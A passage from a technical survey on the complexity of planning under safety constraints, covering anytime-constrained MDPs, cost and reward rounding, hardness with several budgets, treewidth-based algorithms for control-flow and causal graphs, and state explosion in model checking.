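The agent needs to remember only the running total of its past costs. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm therefore plans over pairs $(s, \bar c)$ of a state and a running total. It works forward from the initial state with a total of zero. At each pair, it considers only safe actions, meaning those whose highest possible cost at that step keeps the total within $B$, and adds every pair these actions can lead to. The result is an ordinary MDP without a budget, which any standard planning method can solve.

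On each leg the delivery robot uses 1, 3 or 6 units, so after two legs its total can be 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 or 12. The total is 12 when the robot takes two short cuts that each use 6 units. Both choices were safe when the robot made them, but it now has no charge for the third leg. The planning stage works backwards from the last leg and gives every such dead end a value of minus infinity, so the robot avoids any action that might lead to one. If the reward is the number of short cuts taken, the best policy takes short cuts until one uses 6 units, which gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ short cuts on average.

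McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity $D$ as the largest number of different totals at any one step. For the robot it is 7, after the third leg, although three legs with three possible costs each allow 27 sequences of costs. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and at most $n$ possible costs for each action, the algorithm takes time

$$O(H S^2 A n D).$$

The factors come from $H$ steps, up to $SD$ pairs at each step, $A$ actions at each pair, and up to $nS$ pairs that an action can lead to. If the agent has to learn how the environment behaves, the experience it needs also grows in proportion to $D$.

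### Cost precision

In the worst case $D$ grows exponentially with the horizon, because every sequence of choices can produce a different total. Short costs prevent this. Suppose every cost is a whole number of at most $k$ bits, after a change of units if necessary. Its size is then at most $2^k - 1$, so a total over $H$ steps lies strictly between $-2^k H$ and $2^k H$ and can take fewer than $2^{k+1}H$ values. With $d$ budgets the planner tracks $d$ totals at once, so

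$$D \leq H^d \, 2^{(k+1)d}.$$

For any fixed number of budgets, planning under anytime constraints is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the cost precision $k$. It takes polynomial time if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

McMahan and Zhu note that their algorithms run in polynomial time on any real system, because modern computers store numbers with fixed precision, but that a large $k$ or $d$ can make the algorithms require too much computation to be practical. The table below gives the bound on $D$ for a horizon of 100 steps. The last column shows the estimated running time for 100 states, two actions and fixed costs, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

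| Bits per cost ($k$) | Budgets ($d$) | Bound on $D$ | Estimated running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 25,600 | 51 seconds |
| 31 | 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 27 years |
| 7 | 3 | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | About 1,060 years |

The remark is correct but useful only when costs are coarse. A computer that stores totals as 64-bit numbers can represent at most $2^{64}$ of them, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. That limit is constant, so the running time is polynomial in everything else, but no machine can work through a table of that size.

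These are upper bounds, and short problems may stay far below them. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact algorithm took about a minute on a problem with 15 take-or-leave decisions and random costs between 0 and 1. Almost every combination of such costs has a different total, so there were about $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ totals. If the costs had been whole numbers from 0 to 127, there could have been at most 1,906 totals.

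Large costs are not a problem in themselves. Costs of 3,000,000 and 5,000,000 need only three bits if the unit is a million. If the first cost changes to 3,000,001, the common unit shrinks to 1 and the costs need 23 bits.

When costs are non-negative whole numbers, a safe total lies between 0 and the budget $B$, so there are at most $B + 1$ safe totals, however long the horizon is. For example, a controller that measures battery use in whole percentage points never has to distinguish more than 101 safe totals.

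Discounting can undo this advantage. Many models multiply later costs by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. To track a discounted budget, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) replaces the remaining budget $b$ with $(b - c)/\gamma$ after a cost $c$ in the deterministic case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an unspent budget of 9 becomes 10, then 11.11… and then 12.34…, so whole-number costs no longer keep the budget a whole number. McMahan and Zhu's exact method then has infinitely many pairs to consider. Their approximate method still works, because it can stop once the remaining discounted costs are negligible.

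### Several budgets

With one budget, a backward pass finds a safe policy if there is one, but with two budgets, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's proof uses Partition, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose a robot has two batteries with 8 units each and has to drive six legs that use 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 units. On each leg, it draws all its power from one battery. The legs use 16 units in total, so the robot can finish only if it splits them evenly, for example into $4 + 2 + 2$ and $3 + 3 + 2$. If it alternates between the batteries, one has to supply 9 units.

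Finding a safe policy with approximately the best reward is hard because finding any safe policy is hard. An algorithm that always returned a safe policy within some margin of the best reward would solve Partition, no matter how wide the margin.

Partition is only weakly NP-hard, so two budgets remain manageable if the costs have few digits. With more budgets, the main obstacle is the exponent $d$ in the bound on $D$, which is probably unavoidable. If the robot has $d$ batteries, the problem becomes Bin Packing, which asks whether items of given sizes fit into $d$ bins. Klaus Jansen and colleagues proved in 2013 that Bin Packing is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of bins, even if the sizes are written in unary. An algorithm for $d$ budgets that ran in $f(d)$ times a fixed polynomial would therefore imply FPT = W[1], even if it worked only for costs in unary.

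The same difficulty arises when several agents share an environment and each has its own budget. McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, proves that deciding whether any joint policy keeps all the agents within budget is NP-hard for two agents, even with a single state. When costs have low precision, an FPT algorithm finds an equilibrium, which is a safe joint policy from which no agent can gain by safely changing its own behaviour. The algorithm tracks a vector of total costs, one for each agent.

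### Rounding the costs

A planner can round costs that are too fine-grained. McMahan and Zhu choose a unit $\ell$ and round each cost down to a multiple of it before adding it to the total. Rounding lowers each cost by less than $\ell$, so over $H$ steps any excess over the budget is less than $H\ell$. Suppose the budget is 10, the unit is 1, and the agent takes three actions that cost 3.9 each. The planner records a total of 9, which is within the budget, but the true total is 11.7.

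A safe policy stays within budget when costs are rounded down, so the planner never excludes the best safe policy, and the policy it returns earns at least as much. To limit overspending to $\varepsilon$, the planner sets $\ell = \varepsilon/H$. With one budget, the number of rounded totals is at most $H^2 c_{\max}/\varepsilon + 2$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost. For 100 steps, costs of up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, there are at most 10,002 totals, regardless of how many digits the original costs have.

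If exceeding the budget is unacceptable, the designer can run the same algorithm with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$. The agent then stays within $B$, but the algorithm guarantees only the best reward for the smaller budget, which may be much lower. For instance, the courier robot earns 14 with 10 units of charge but only 9 with 9.9 units.

Rounding is efficient only if $c_{\max}$ is not much larger than the budget or the size of the problem. This condition matters when costs can be negative. McMahan and Zhu give an example, again based on Partition, in which one action has a large negative cost, every other cost is an even number, and the budget is 1. Allowing the total to exceed the budget by less than 1 makes no difference, because no total lies strictly between 1 and 2, so planning with this tolerance is still NP-hard.

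McMahan and Zhu tested the method on random knapsack problems with values and weights between 0 and 1. The rounded policy earns at least the best safe reward, and the reduced-budget policy earns at most that, so if the two rewards are close, both are near the optimum. With $\varepsilon$ set at 10 per cent of the budget, the rewards stayed close even in the worst of ten trials at each horizon from 10 to 50 steps. For 100 steps, the rounded planner took 2 seconds. When it could use up to twice the budget, it took at most 0.0008 seconds.

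The tests are weak evidence about hard problems. All of them had a single state, and random knapsack problems are usually much easier than the worst case. The timing tests had a budget of 100, which 100 costs of at most 1 cannot exceed, so every policy was safe. In the fastest run at 100 steps, a rounding unit of 1 turned practically every cost into 0.

### Rounding the rewards

McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* presents a method that keeps strictly to the budget and loses only a little reward. It computes the lowest cost of earning each reward. For the courier robot, the lowest cost is 5 for a reward of 7, 6 for a reward of 9, 10 for a reward of 14 and 11 for a reward of 16. With a budget of 10, the highest reward is therefore 14. If the planner rounds the rewards, the agent may earn slightly less than it could have, but it never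 exceeds the budget because the costs are exact.

In an MDP, the planner tracks a demand, the expected reward the agent still has to earn. At each step it chooses an action and sets a demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average of the new demands is at least the current demand. For example, an agent with a demand of 10 and no immediate reward could set a demand of 12 in a state it reaches with probability 0.75 and a demand of 4 in the only other state, since $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 4 = 10$. Choosing the demands is itself a knapsack problem, so the planner goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sum after each.

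This gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. It covers deterministic policies under a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint. The question had been open for nearly 25 years for expectation constraints. The scheme does not extend to chance constraints or to several budgets, because even finding a safe policy is NP-hard in those cases.

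The running time is $O(H^7 S^5 A \, r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. For 100 steps, ten states, two actions and $r_{\max} = \varepsilon = 1$, this is $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would take more than 600 years at a billion operations per second. McMahan describes a variant that is quadratically faster. Even so, the exact algorithm is better when costs are coarse.

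### Mixed constraints and small risks

Many systems have to satisfy several kinds of constraint at once. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its expected carbon dioxide emissions low, and must limit the risk of wear and tear. McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of such constraints, including chance constraints, for which no polynomial-time approximation had been known. Its policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within every limit, but it may exceed each limit by a small $\varepsilon$.

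The algorithm divides an allowance, which for a chance constraint is a probability of failure, among the possible next states. Suppose the vehicle's allowance is 0.05, and it will meet good weather with probability 0.9 and a storm with probability 0.1. The algorithm can assign 0 to good weather and 0.5 to the storm, because $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. There are exponentially many ways to divide an allowance, so the algorithm again treats the next states one at a time and rounds as it goes.

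For a chance constraint, the guarantee is that the total exceeds $B + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta + \varepsilon$. This is reasonable when the permitted risk $\delta$ is 5 per cent. If $\delta$ is one in a million, $\varepsilon$ has to be about as small, and a running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ can grow by a factor of a million or more.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, round in the opposite direction, raising every cost and lowering the budget. Any policy that passes the rounded check therefore satisfies the original chance constraint, but the check can reject a safe policy whose total cost often falls just below the budget. Their main result concerns how much data an agent needs in an unknown environment. They assume access to a planner for the rounded problem and do not claim that one can run in polynomial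 time.

Other work from 2026 also adds a budget to the state. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for AI agents that work over many turns, and limits the probability of overspending separately for each starting budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) considers tasks without a natural end, where the constraint applies to the long-run average. Its algorithm records the accumulated violation over $T$ steps on a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt{T}$, which has about four million points for 10,000 steps. It penalises further violations instead of forbidding them, and the total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per step tends to zero.

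### Limits on future costs

An anytime constraint limits the cost the agent has already accumulated. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead requires that, after every history that can occur, the expected discounted future cost stay below a threshold for the current state. For example, a robot that enters a crowded area must have a low expected collision cost from that point, even if it has been unusually safe up to then.

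Here too the agent benefits from remembering its past. In Gan and Mandal's example, a process starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$, where the agent can take an action with reward 1 and cost 1. The threshold is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in the other two states. An agent that looks only at its current state can never take the action, because it might have come from $s_1$, but an agent that remembers where it started can take it whenever it came from $s_2$.

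Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy can depend only on the current state. If it can depend on the whole history, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$. Although the number of histories grows exponentially, the agent only has to store two numbers, the expected reward and the expected cost that it still has to deliver, and update them after each step.

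## Treewidth and causal structure

In large systems, each part often interacts directly with only a few others. Treewidth measures how far this network of interactions is from being a tree. When the treewidth is small, a computer can often check the system piece by piece. But several different graphs can describe the same system, and the treewidth can be small in one and very large in another.

### Tree decompositions

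A tree decomposition of a graph arranges sets of its vertices, called bags, in a tree. Every vertex must be in at least one bag, the two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions.

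A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, and a cycle has treewidth 2. A graph with an edge between every pair of its $n$ vertices has treewidth $n - 1$, and two fully connected layers of $w$ neurons have treewidth $w$.

Suppose a museum has six junctions, A to F, and eight corridors, AB, AC, BC, BD, CD, DE, DF and EF. The bags {A, B, C}, {B, C, D} and {D, E, F}, arranged in a row, form a tree decomposition of width 2. Each corridor has both ends in one of the bags, and B, C and D each appear in two neighbouring bags. No decomposition has width 1, because the graph contains cycles.

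Finding the fewest guards that cover every corridor is the Vertex Cover problem again. Dynamic programming solves it one bag at a time:

1. In {A, B, C}, two guards are enough if at least one of them stands at B or C and A gets the other where necessary. If neither B nor C has a guard, corridor BC is unguarded. The computer records the cost of each choice at B and C and can then forget A.
2. In {B, C, D}, the cheapest total is three with a guard at D. Without one, B and C both need guards, and the total is two. The computer can now forget B and C.
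3. In {D, E, F}, a guard at D leaves only corridor EF, so one more guard brings the total to four. Without a guard at D, both E and F need one, and the total is again four.

The museum therefore needs four guards. The program can discard A after the first step because every route from A to the rest of the museum passes through B or C. In general, a bag separates the parts of the graph on either side of it, so the program only has to record how choices inside the bag affect the part already processed.

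A bag in a decomposition of width $t$ allows at most $2^{t+1}$ placements of guards, and a graph with $n$ vertices needs at most $n$ bags. A museum with 1,000 junctions and treewidth 2 therefore has at most 8,000 placements to consider across all bags, even if it needs 400 guards. A search that branches on each guard could have $2^{400}$ branches.

Finding the treewidth of a graph is NP-complete. Hans Bodlaender's 1996 algorithm takes linear time for any fixed treewidth $k$, but its running time includes a factor of $k^{O(k^3)}$, as Sankaranarayanan notes in *Reachability Analysis using Message Passing over Tree Decompositions*. If the hidden constant were 1, that factor would be about $2 \times 10^{87}$ for $k = 5$. Engineers usually use heuristics instead. A decomposition that is wider than necessary slows the computation but does not make the answer wrong.

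### Courcelle's theorem

The same method solves many other problems, and a theorem of Bruno Courcelle covers a large class of them. It concerns monadic second-order logic, which can describe a graph with statements about vertices and sets of vertices. For example, a graph can be coloured with three colours if its vertices can be divided into three sets so that no edge has both ends in the same set. A safety constraint can also be written this way, because a system is safe exactly when there is a set of states that contains the start, contains no forbidden state, and has no move leading out of it.

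*Parameterized Complexity of CTL* (Lück, Meier and Schindler, 2014) states the theorem as a running time of $f(t, |\varphi|) \cdot n$ for checking a formula $\varphi$ on a graph of treewidth $t$, and extends it so that it can be applied to the structure of temporal formulas. Checking any property the logic can express is therefore FPT, with treewidth and formula length as parameters. For example, three-colouring takes linear time on graphs of any fixed treewidth.

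The theorem guarantees only that $f$ is computable, so $f$ can be astronomically large even for a treewidth of 3. The theorem is useful for showing that a problem is FPT, but a practical program usually needs an algorithm designed for that problem, with a known factor such as $2^{t+1}$.

### Three different graphs

The state graph of a system has one vertex for each state and one edge for each move. The causal graph has one vertex for each variable, and an edge wherever one variable affects how another can change. The graph of a formula has one vertex for each variable and joins two vertices if their variables occur in the same constraint. When an engineer unrolls a system over many steps, the formula's graph contains a copy of each system variable for every step.

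Suppose an agent controls 30 independent switches and can flip one at a time. The causal graph has no edges, so its treewidth is 0. The state graph has $2^{30}$ vertices with 30 neighbours each. Its treewidth is at least 30, because every graph of treewidth $t$ has a vertex with at most $t$ neighbours.

The 40-bit counter that must never reach all ones is the reverse case. Its state graph is a single path, which has treewidth 1. But whether a bit flips depends on all the lower bits, so the causal graph has an edge between every pair of bits and has treewidth 39.

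Unrolling a causal graph over time can greatly increase its treewidth. If 100 variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, the causal graph has treewidth 1. It becomes a grid with 100 rows when unrolled over many steps. *Factored Planning* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2006) proves that for $n$ variables the treewidth of the unrolled graph can reach $n$ once there are more than $n$ steps. A SAT solver that receives the unrolled formula may therefore have little of the original structure to work with.

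In *Treewidth in Verification*, Ferrara, Pan and Vardi (2005) saw little reason to expect the state graph of a real system of communicating components to have small treewidth. The graph showing which components communicate is more likely to have small treewidth, because physical layout often limits the connections. But they proved that many verification problems remain hard when only this communication graph has small treewidth.

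### Programs without goto

Small treewidth is realistic for one important kind of graph, the control-flow graph of a program. This graph has a vertex for each statement and an edge from it to each statement that can come next. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that programs without goto statements have control-flow graphs of constant treewidth. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (Chatterjee and Łącki, 2013) gives the bounds as 3 for Pascal and 6 for C, however long the program is.

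This is because programmers build such programs by nesting blocks. A sequence, conditional or loop normally has one entry point and one exit point. To connect the block to the rest of the program, a tree decomposition only has to keep these two points in a bag and can drop everything inside the block. A width of 2 would be enough for programs built only from these three kinds of block. Statements such as "break" and "return" let control leave a block early, but only for a few fixed places, such as the end of the loop or function, so they add only a few vertices to each bag. A goto can jump to any label, so a program with enough gotos can have a control-flow graph of any treewidth.

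Because the bags follow the nesting, a compiler can produce the decomposition in a single pass over the parsed program, without the slow search that general graphs require.

A control-flow graph leaves out the values of the program's variables. If no path in the graph leads to the statement that deletes a database, the program never deletes the database. If there is such a path, the program may still be unable to take it because the conditions along it contradict one another. An exact check has to include the values, but a single 32-bit variable multiplies the number of states by about four billion, and Thorup's bound does not apply to the larger graph that results.

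It also does not apply to programs that run concurrently. Two threads that each pass through $n$ statements in a fixed order have control-flow graphs of treewidth 1, but their joint state graph is an $n$-by-$n$ grid of treewidth $n$. *Algorithms for Algebraic Path Properties in Concurrent Systems of Constant Treewidth Components* (2015) gives faster algorithms for systems whose components each have constant treewidth, even if the whole system does not.

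### Hitting probabilities

If the branches of a control-flow graph have probabilities, for example from measurements of how often a program takes each one, the graph becomes a Markov chain, which is an MDP in which the player has no choices. The hitting probability of a set of states is the probability that a run ever reaches the set. If the set contains the forbidden states, this is the probability that the run violates the safety constraint.

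Asadi and colleagues calculate hitting probabilities by removing states one at a time. If state $a$ leads to $b$ with probability 0.5 and $b$ leads to $c$ with probability 0.2, removing $b$ adds $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ to the probability of moving directly from $a$ to $c$. The algorithm does the same for every other pair of states where the first leads to $b$ and $b$ leads to the second. If $b$ can return to itself, the algorithm first scales up $b$'s other transition probabilities so that they add up to 1. These steps preserve the hitting probabilities of the remaining states. When only the target is left, the algorithm calculates the hitting probabilities of the removed states in reverse order.

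A state can have up to $n$ predecessors and $n$ successors, so removing all $n$ states in an arbitrary order can take about $n^3$ steps. A tree decomposition supplies a better order. The algorithm takes a bag at the end of a branch and removes a state that appears in no other bag. All the neighbours of that state are in the same bag, so for width $t$ there are at most $t$ of them and the removal takes about $t^2$ steps. The new edges also lie within the bag, so the decomposition remains valid. With $m$ transitions, the running time is

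$$O((n + m)\, t^2).$$

For 100,000 states and a width of 9, $n t^2$ is about 8 million, while $n^3$ is $10^{15}$. Asadi and colleagues prove the same bound for any system of $m$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns whose graph has treewidth $t$. They use the result to calculate discounted rewards and long-run averages.

For MDPs, the algorithm uses strategy iteration. Fixing the player's strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and the algorithm calculates the value of every state. It then switches each of the player's choices to the successor with the highest value and repeats the calculation until no choice changes. With $\kappa$ rounds, this takes $O(\kappa (n + m) t^2)$ time. Since $\kappa$ can be exponential in the worst case, the bound does not prove that solving MDPs this way is FPT. Linear programming already solves these problems in polynomial time, so the benefit of small treewidth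 here is speed.

Asadi and colleagues tested their method on the control-flow graphs of 40 Java programs from the DaCapo benchmark suite. A standard tool found decompositions of width 9 or less for all of them. The largest program, Xerces, has 50,279 vertices and 53,639 edges. These are the times for its hitting probabilities, including those of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and of two probabilistic model checkers, Storm and Prism:

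| Method | Markov chain | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | 0.056 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| Gaussian elimination | 2.5 seconds | Not applicable |
| Value iteration | Not applicable | 4.6 seconds |
| Ordinary strategy iteration | Not applicable | 9.9 seconds |
| Gurobi | 16 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Storm | 23 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Prism | 159 seconds | 127 seconds |

The shapes of these graphs come from real software, but Asadi and colleagues randomly chose the probabilities and which vertices the player controls. Xerces is also easier than its size suggests, because it consists of 2,129 functions averaging 24 vertices each. The speed advantage nearly disappears when the functions are very small. On JUnit, whose 453 functions average fewer than ten vertices, the new method was only about 1.5 times as fast as Gaussian elimination for Markov chains.

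### Certainty and opponents

Some constraints require success with probability one. A robot that has a one-in-ten chance of docking on each attempt and can always try again will dock with probability one, even though an endless series of failures is conceivable. Chatterjee and Łącki use the term "almost-sure reachability" for the problem of finding all states from which a controller can reach its target with probability one. The exact probabilities do not affect the answer, which is the largest set of states that no random move can leave and within which every state has a path to the target.

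Chatterjee and Łącki calculate this set by dynamic programming. For each bag, their algorithm tries every subset of the bag's states as the part that belongs to the answer, and records which states in the subset can reach one another. For treewidth $k$ this takes time $O(n \cdot k^{2.38} \cdot 2^k)$, compared with $O(n \cdot k \sqrt{nk})$ for the best earlier method. If the hidden constants are equal, the new bound is lower only for systems with more than about 96,000 states when $k = 6$, and more than about 12.5 million when $k = 9$. Their second algorithm has no exponential factor and takes time $O(m \cdot k \log n)$.

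They also show how to update the answer, without repeating the whole check, when a designer removes some of the controller's permitted actions. For constant treewidth, each update takes $O(k \log n)$ time on average over a series of removals.

In a parity game, the controller plays against an opponent instead of chance. Every state has a number, and the controller wins an endless run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For a server that handles one request at a time, states in which a request is waiting could have the number 1, states in which the server answers could have 2, and all others could have 0. The controller then wins exactly when no request waits forever.

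In 2003, Jan Obdržálek found a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games of constant treewidth. Such a result places the problem in XP but not necessarily in FPT.

### Causal graphs that are chains

Planning problems usually have too many states to write out, so researchers look for structure in the causal graph. In *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) draw an arrow from variable $x$ to variable $y$ if some action that changes $y$ also changes $x$ or has a precondition on $x$. The variables can have more than two values.

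One of Brafman and Domshlak's examples is a rocket that carries packages between two places. Flying requires fuel and uses it up, and the crew can load or unload a package only at the rocket's current location. The causal graph connects the fuel to the rocket's position and the rocket's position to each package. This graph is a tree, so its treewidth is 1 for any number of packages.

Planning can be hard even when the causal graph has treewidth 1. Giménez and Jonsson (2009), in *Planning over Chain Causal Graphs for Variables with Domains of Size 5*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard even if the causal graph is a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, and no variable has more than five values. Planning is therefore para-NP-hard when parameterized by both the treewidth of the causal graph and the maximum number of values per variable.

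The proof translates a Boolean formula into a chain of variables, and is easiest to follow in a version with eleven values per variable. The first variables in the chain generate a message with one bit for each variable of the formula. The planner chooses the bits, so the message assigns true or false to each of the formula's variables. The later variables in the chain copy the message from one to the next. Each clause has its own stretch of the chain, in which the first variable tests whether the first bit makes the clause true, the second tests the second bit, and so on. If a bit makes the clause true, the variable testing it passes that result on with the message. The final variables can reach their goal values only if every bit has arrived, so the planner cannot skip any. A plan exists exactly when some message makes all the clauses true.

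If the variables in a chain each have only two values, planning takes polynomial time. Giménez and Jonsson left the cases of three and four values open.

Planning is also NP-hard when the causal graph is a star. In Bäckström and Jonsson's proof, each outer variable can change once, to true or to false. The central variable steps through the clauses of a formula and can advance only if some outer variable makes the next clause true.

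### Separate components

Hubie Chen and Omer Giménez determined in 2010 which restrictions on the causal graph alone make planning tractable. As Bäckström and Jonsson report, only the size of the largest connected component matters, where a component is a set of variables connected by arrows, ignoring their direction. If a constant bounds this size, planning takes polynomial time. If a class of causal graphs allows arbitrarily large components, planning for that class has no polynomial-time algorithm unless W[1] is contained in non-uniform FPT, which allows a different algorithm for each parameter value.

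The positive half holds because variables in different components never affect each other. A planner can therefore deal with each component separately, and a component of $c$ variables with $d$ values each has only $d^c$ states. The thirty independent level crossings, for example, need thirty searches through six states each instead of one search through all their combinations. The negative half means that no restriction on the shape of the causal graph, including small treewidth, is enough by itself if it allows large components.

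This hardness is not always NP-hardness. Assuming ETH and Chen and Giménez's condition, Bäckström and Jonsson showed that planning is neither in P nor NP-complete when the components grow only as fast as a fixed power of the logarithm of the number of variables. ETH was refuted in October 2026, but the argument still works if ETH is replaced by the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is still open. Planning with such small components takes time $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$, so if it were NP-complete, 3-SAT would have a similarly fast algorithm, which the hypothesis rules out.

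### How often each variable changes

Few systems split into small independent components. Brafman and Domshlak found a broader tractable case by combining the treewidth $w$ of the causal graph with the local depth $\delta$, which is the smallest number such that some working plan changes no variable more than $\delta$ times. A fuelled rocket needs a plan of 201 actions to deliver 100 packages, but no variable has to change more than twice, so $\delta = 2$.

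Their planner lists every schedule of at most $d$ changes for each variable, starting with $d = 1$. A schedule specifies which actions change the variable and when. The planner then tries to choose one schedule per variable so that neighbours in the causal graph agree. For example, the rocket must be in the right place whenever the crew loads a package. Dynamic programming solves this like the museum guards problem, with schedules in place of guards. If no choice works, the planner increases $d$ by one and tries again.

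With $n$ variables and at most $a$ actions that change any one variable, the total time is

$$O\big(n\,(n \delta a)^{w\delta + \delta}\big).$$

The exponent is $(w+1)\delta$ because a bag has up to $w + 1$ variables and each variable has up to about $(n\delta a)^{\delta}$ schedules. The degree grows with both $w$ and $\delta$, so this is an XP result. For the 100 packages, the bound is about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ steps, or half a day at a billion steps per second. If some variable had to change four times, the bound would be about $5 \times 10^{27}$ steps, or 160 billion years at the same speed.

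The bound has to include $\delta$ because variables with very simple connections can still need to change an enormous number of times. Suppose 20 levers stand in a row, each with positions 0, 1 and 2, and all start at 0. The first lever moves freely, one position at a time. Every other lever can enter its middle position only while the lever before it is at 2, and leave it only while that lever is at 0. To move one of these levers from one end to the other, an operator has to move the previous lever across and back. The number of crossings doubles with each lever, so moving the last lever across once takes $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ crossings of the first, which changes position about a million times.

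The causal graph of the levers is a chain with $w = 1$, but $\delta$ is 1,048,576. If the last lever must never reach position 2, the system is unsafe, but the shortest violation takes about two million moves. Giménez and Jonsson credit Domshlak and Dinitz with discovering in 2001 that chains of three-valued variables can require exponentially long plans. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) proves that two-valued variables can also require them when the causal graph is allowed to be any acyclic graph.

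A small $\delta$ alone is not enough either. In a direct translation of 3-SAT, each variable of the formula has one action that sets it to true and another that sets it to false, and neither can be undone. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has the right value. Every variable changes at most once, so $\delta = 1$, but finding a plan is as hard as solving the formula. The problem is hard because the causal graph connects each clause to its three variables and can therefore have large treewidth.

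Brafman and Domshlak compare their planner with one that unrolls the system over $m$ steps, and find that theirs scales better when $w\delta$ is smaller than both $wm$ and $n$. They expect this condition to hold for machines such as spacecraft, in which many parts contribute to a plan but each takes only a few actions, though they report no experiments.

When their method is used for safety checking, a plan is a route to a forbidden state. A safe system has no such plan, so the planner keeps increasing $d$ forever. An engineer can stop the search only with a separate guarantee that no variable needs to change more than a certain number of times. The hardware sometimes provides this guarantee, for instance if each valve can open only once.

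### Proving safety from local dependencies

Sankaranarayanan uses a similar dependency graph to prove the safety of systems whose variables are real numbers, such as positions and speeds, and change step by step according to nonlinear equations. The method makes a tree decomposition of the graph and keeps, for each bag, a set of grid cells that covers all the combinations of values the bag's variables can take. For a chain of 20 variables with 100 grid cells each, there are 19 bags of 10,000 cells, or 190,000 cells in total. A single grid over all 20 variables would have $10^{40}$ cells.

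Keeping the bags separate loses some information. Suppose a system with three variables can reach only the states (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 2), and the bags contain the first two variables and the last two. The first bag records the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the second records (1, 1) and (1, 2). These pairs are also consistent with (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1), which the system never reaches. The system is safe if none of the consistent states is forbidden, but a forbidden one may be a false alarm because the system may never reach it. Sankaranarayanan found many systems with small enough treewidth for this method, but also some benchmarks whose treewidth is too large even though each variable depends on only a few others.

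## The number of states and the size of an abstraction

Checking reachability and answering many questions about MDPs take time polynomial in the number of states, but a short description can generate exponentially many states, as with the thirty level crossings. This is called state explosion. Engineers often check an abstraction instead, which is a smaller model that merges many of the original states.

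### State explosion

Suppose a waterworks has 30 pumps, each on or off, and an operator can switch one pump at a time. There are $2^{30}$ states, or about 1.07 billion, with 30 moves from each. At a billion moves per second, a search of every move takes about half a minute. Marking the visited states takes one bit per state, or 134 megabytes. With 60 pumps, the same search would take about 2,200 years and 144 petabytes, although the description of the system is only twice as long.

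The length of the constraint usually matters much less than the number of states. *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2005) cites a running time of $|S| \cdot 2^{|\varphi|}$ for checking a formula $\varphi$ of linear temporal logic on a system with $|S|$ states. Although this grows exponentially with the formula's length $|\varphi|$, in practice $\varphi$ is short and $|S|$ is huge.

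### The number of components as a parameter

A system of $k$ components with $n$ states each has up to $n^k$ joint states. Checking whether the system can reach a forbidden state is in XP with $k$ as the parameter, because a computer can search all the joint states.

Demri and colleagues proved that this problem is hard for AW[SAT], a class that contains W[1], W[2] and every other numbered level of the W-hierarchy. An FPT algorithm for it would collapse all those levels into FPT. The proof uses $k + 2$ components to simulate a Turing machine with $k$ tape cells. Each cell has its own component, which stores the cell's symbol, and the other two components store the position of the machine's head and its internal state. All components have to move together, and each joint move applies one of the machine's rules at one position. The system can reach a certain state exactly when the machine accepts.

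The problem is just as hard if every component is deterministic, or if only two components take part in each move. If the check covers a bounded number of steps and that number is also part of the parameter, the problem is W[1]-complete, which is easier but still not FPT unless FPT = W[1].

The hardness depends on components with many states. If no component has more than $s$ states, there are at most $s^k$ joint states, so the problem is FPT when parameterized by $k$ and $s$ together. For the 30 pumps, $s^k$ is $2^{30}$, which is still manageable.

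### Abstraction and false alarms

An abstraction assigns each state of the original system to an abstract state. The version that engineers use to prove safety follows three rules:

- An abstract state is a starting state if at least one of its members is.
- An abstract state is forbidden if at least one of its members is.
- There is a move from abstract state $A$ to abstract state $B$ if at least one member of $A$ can move to a member of $B$.

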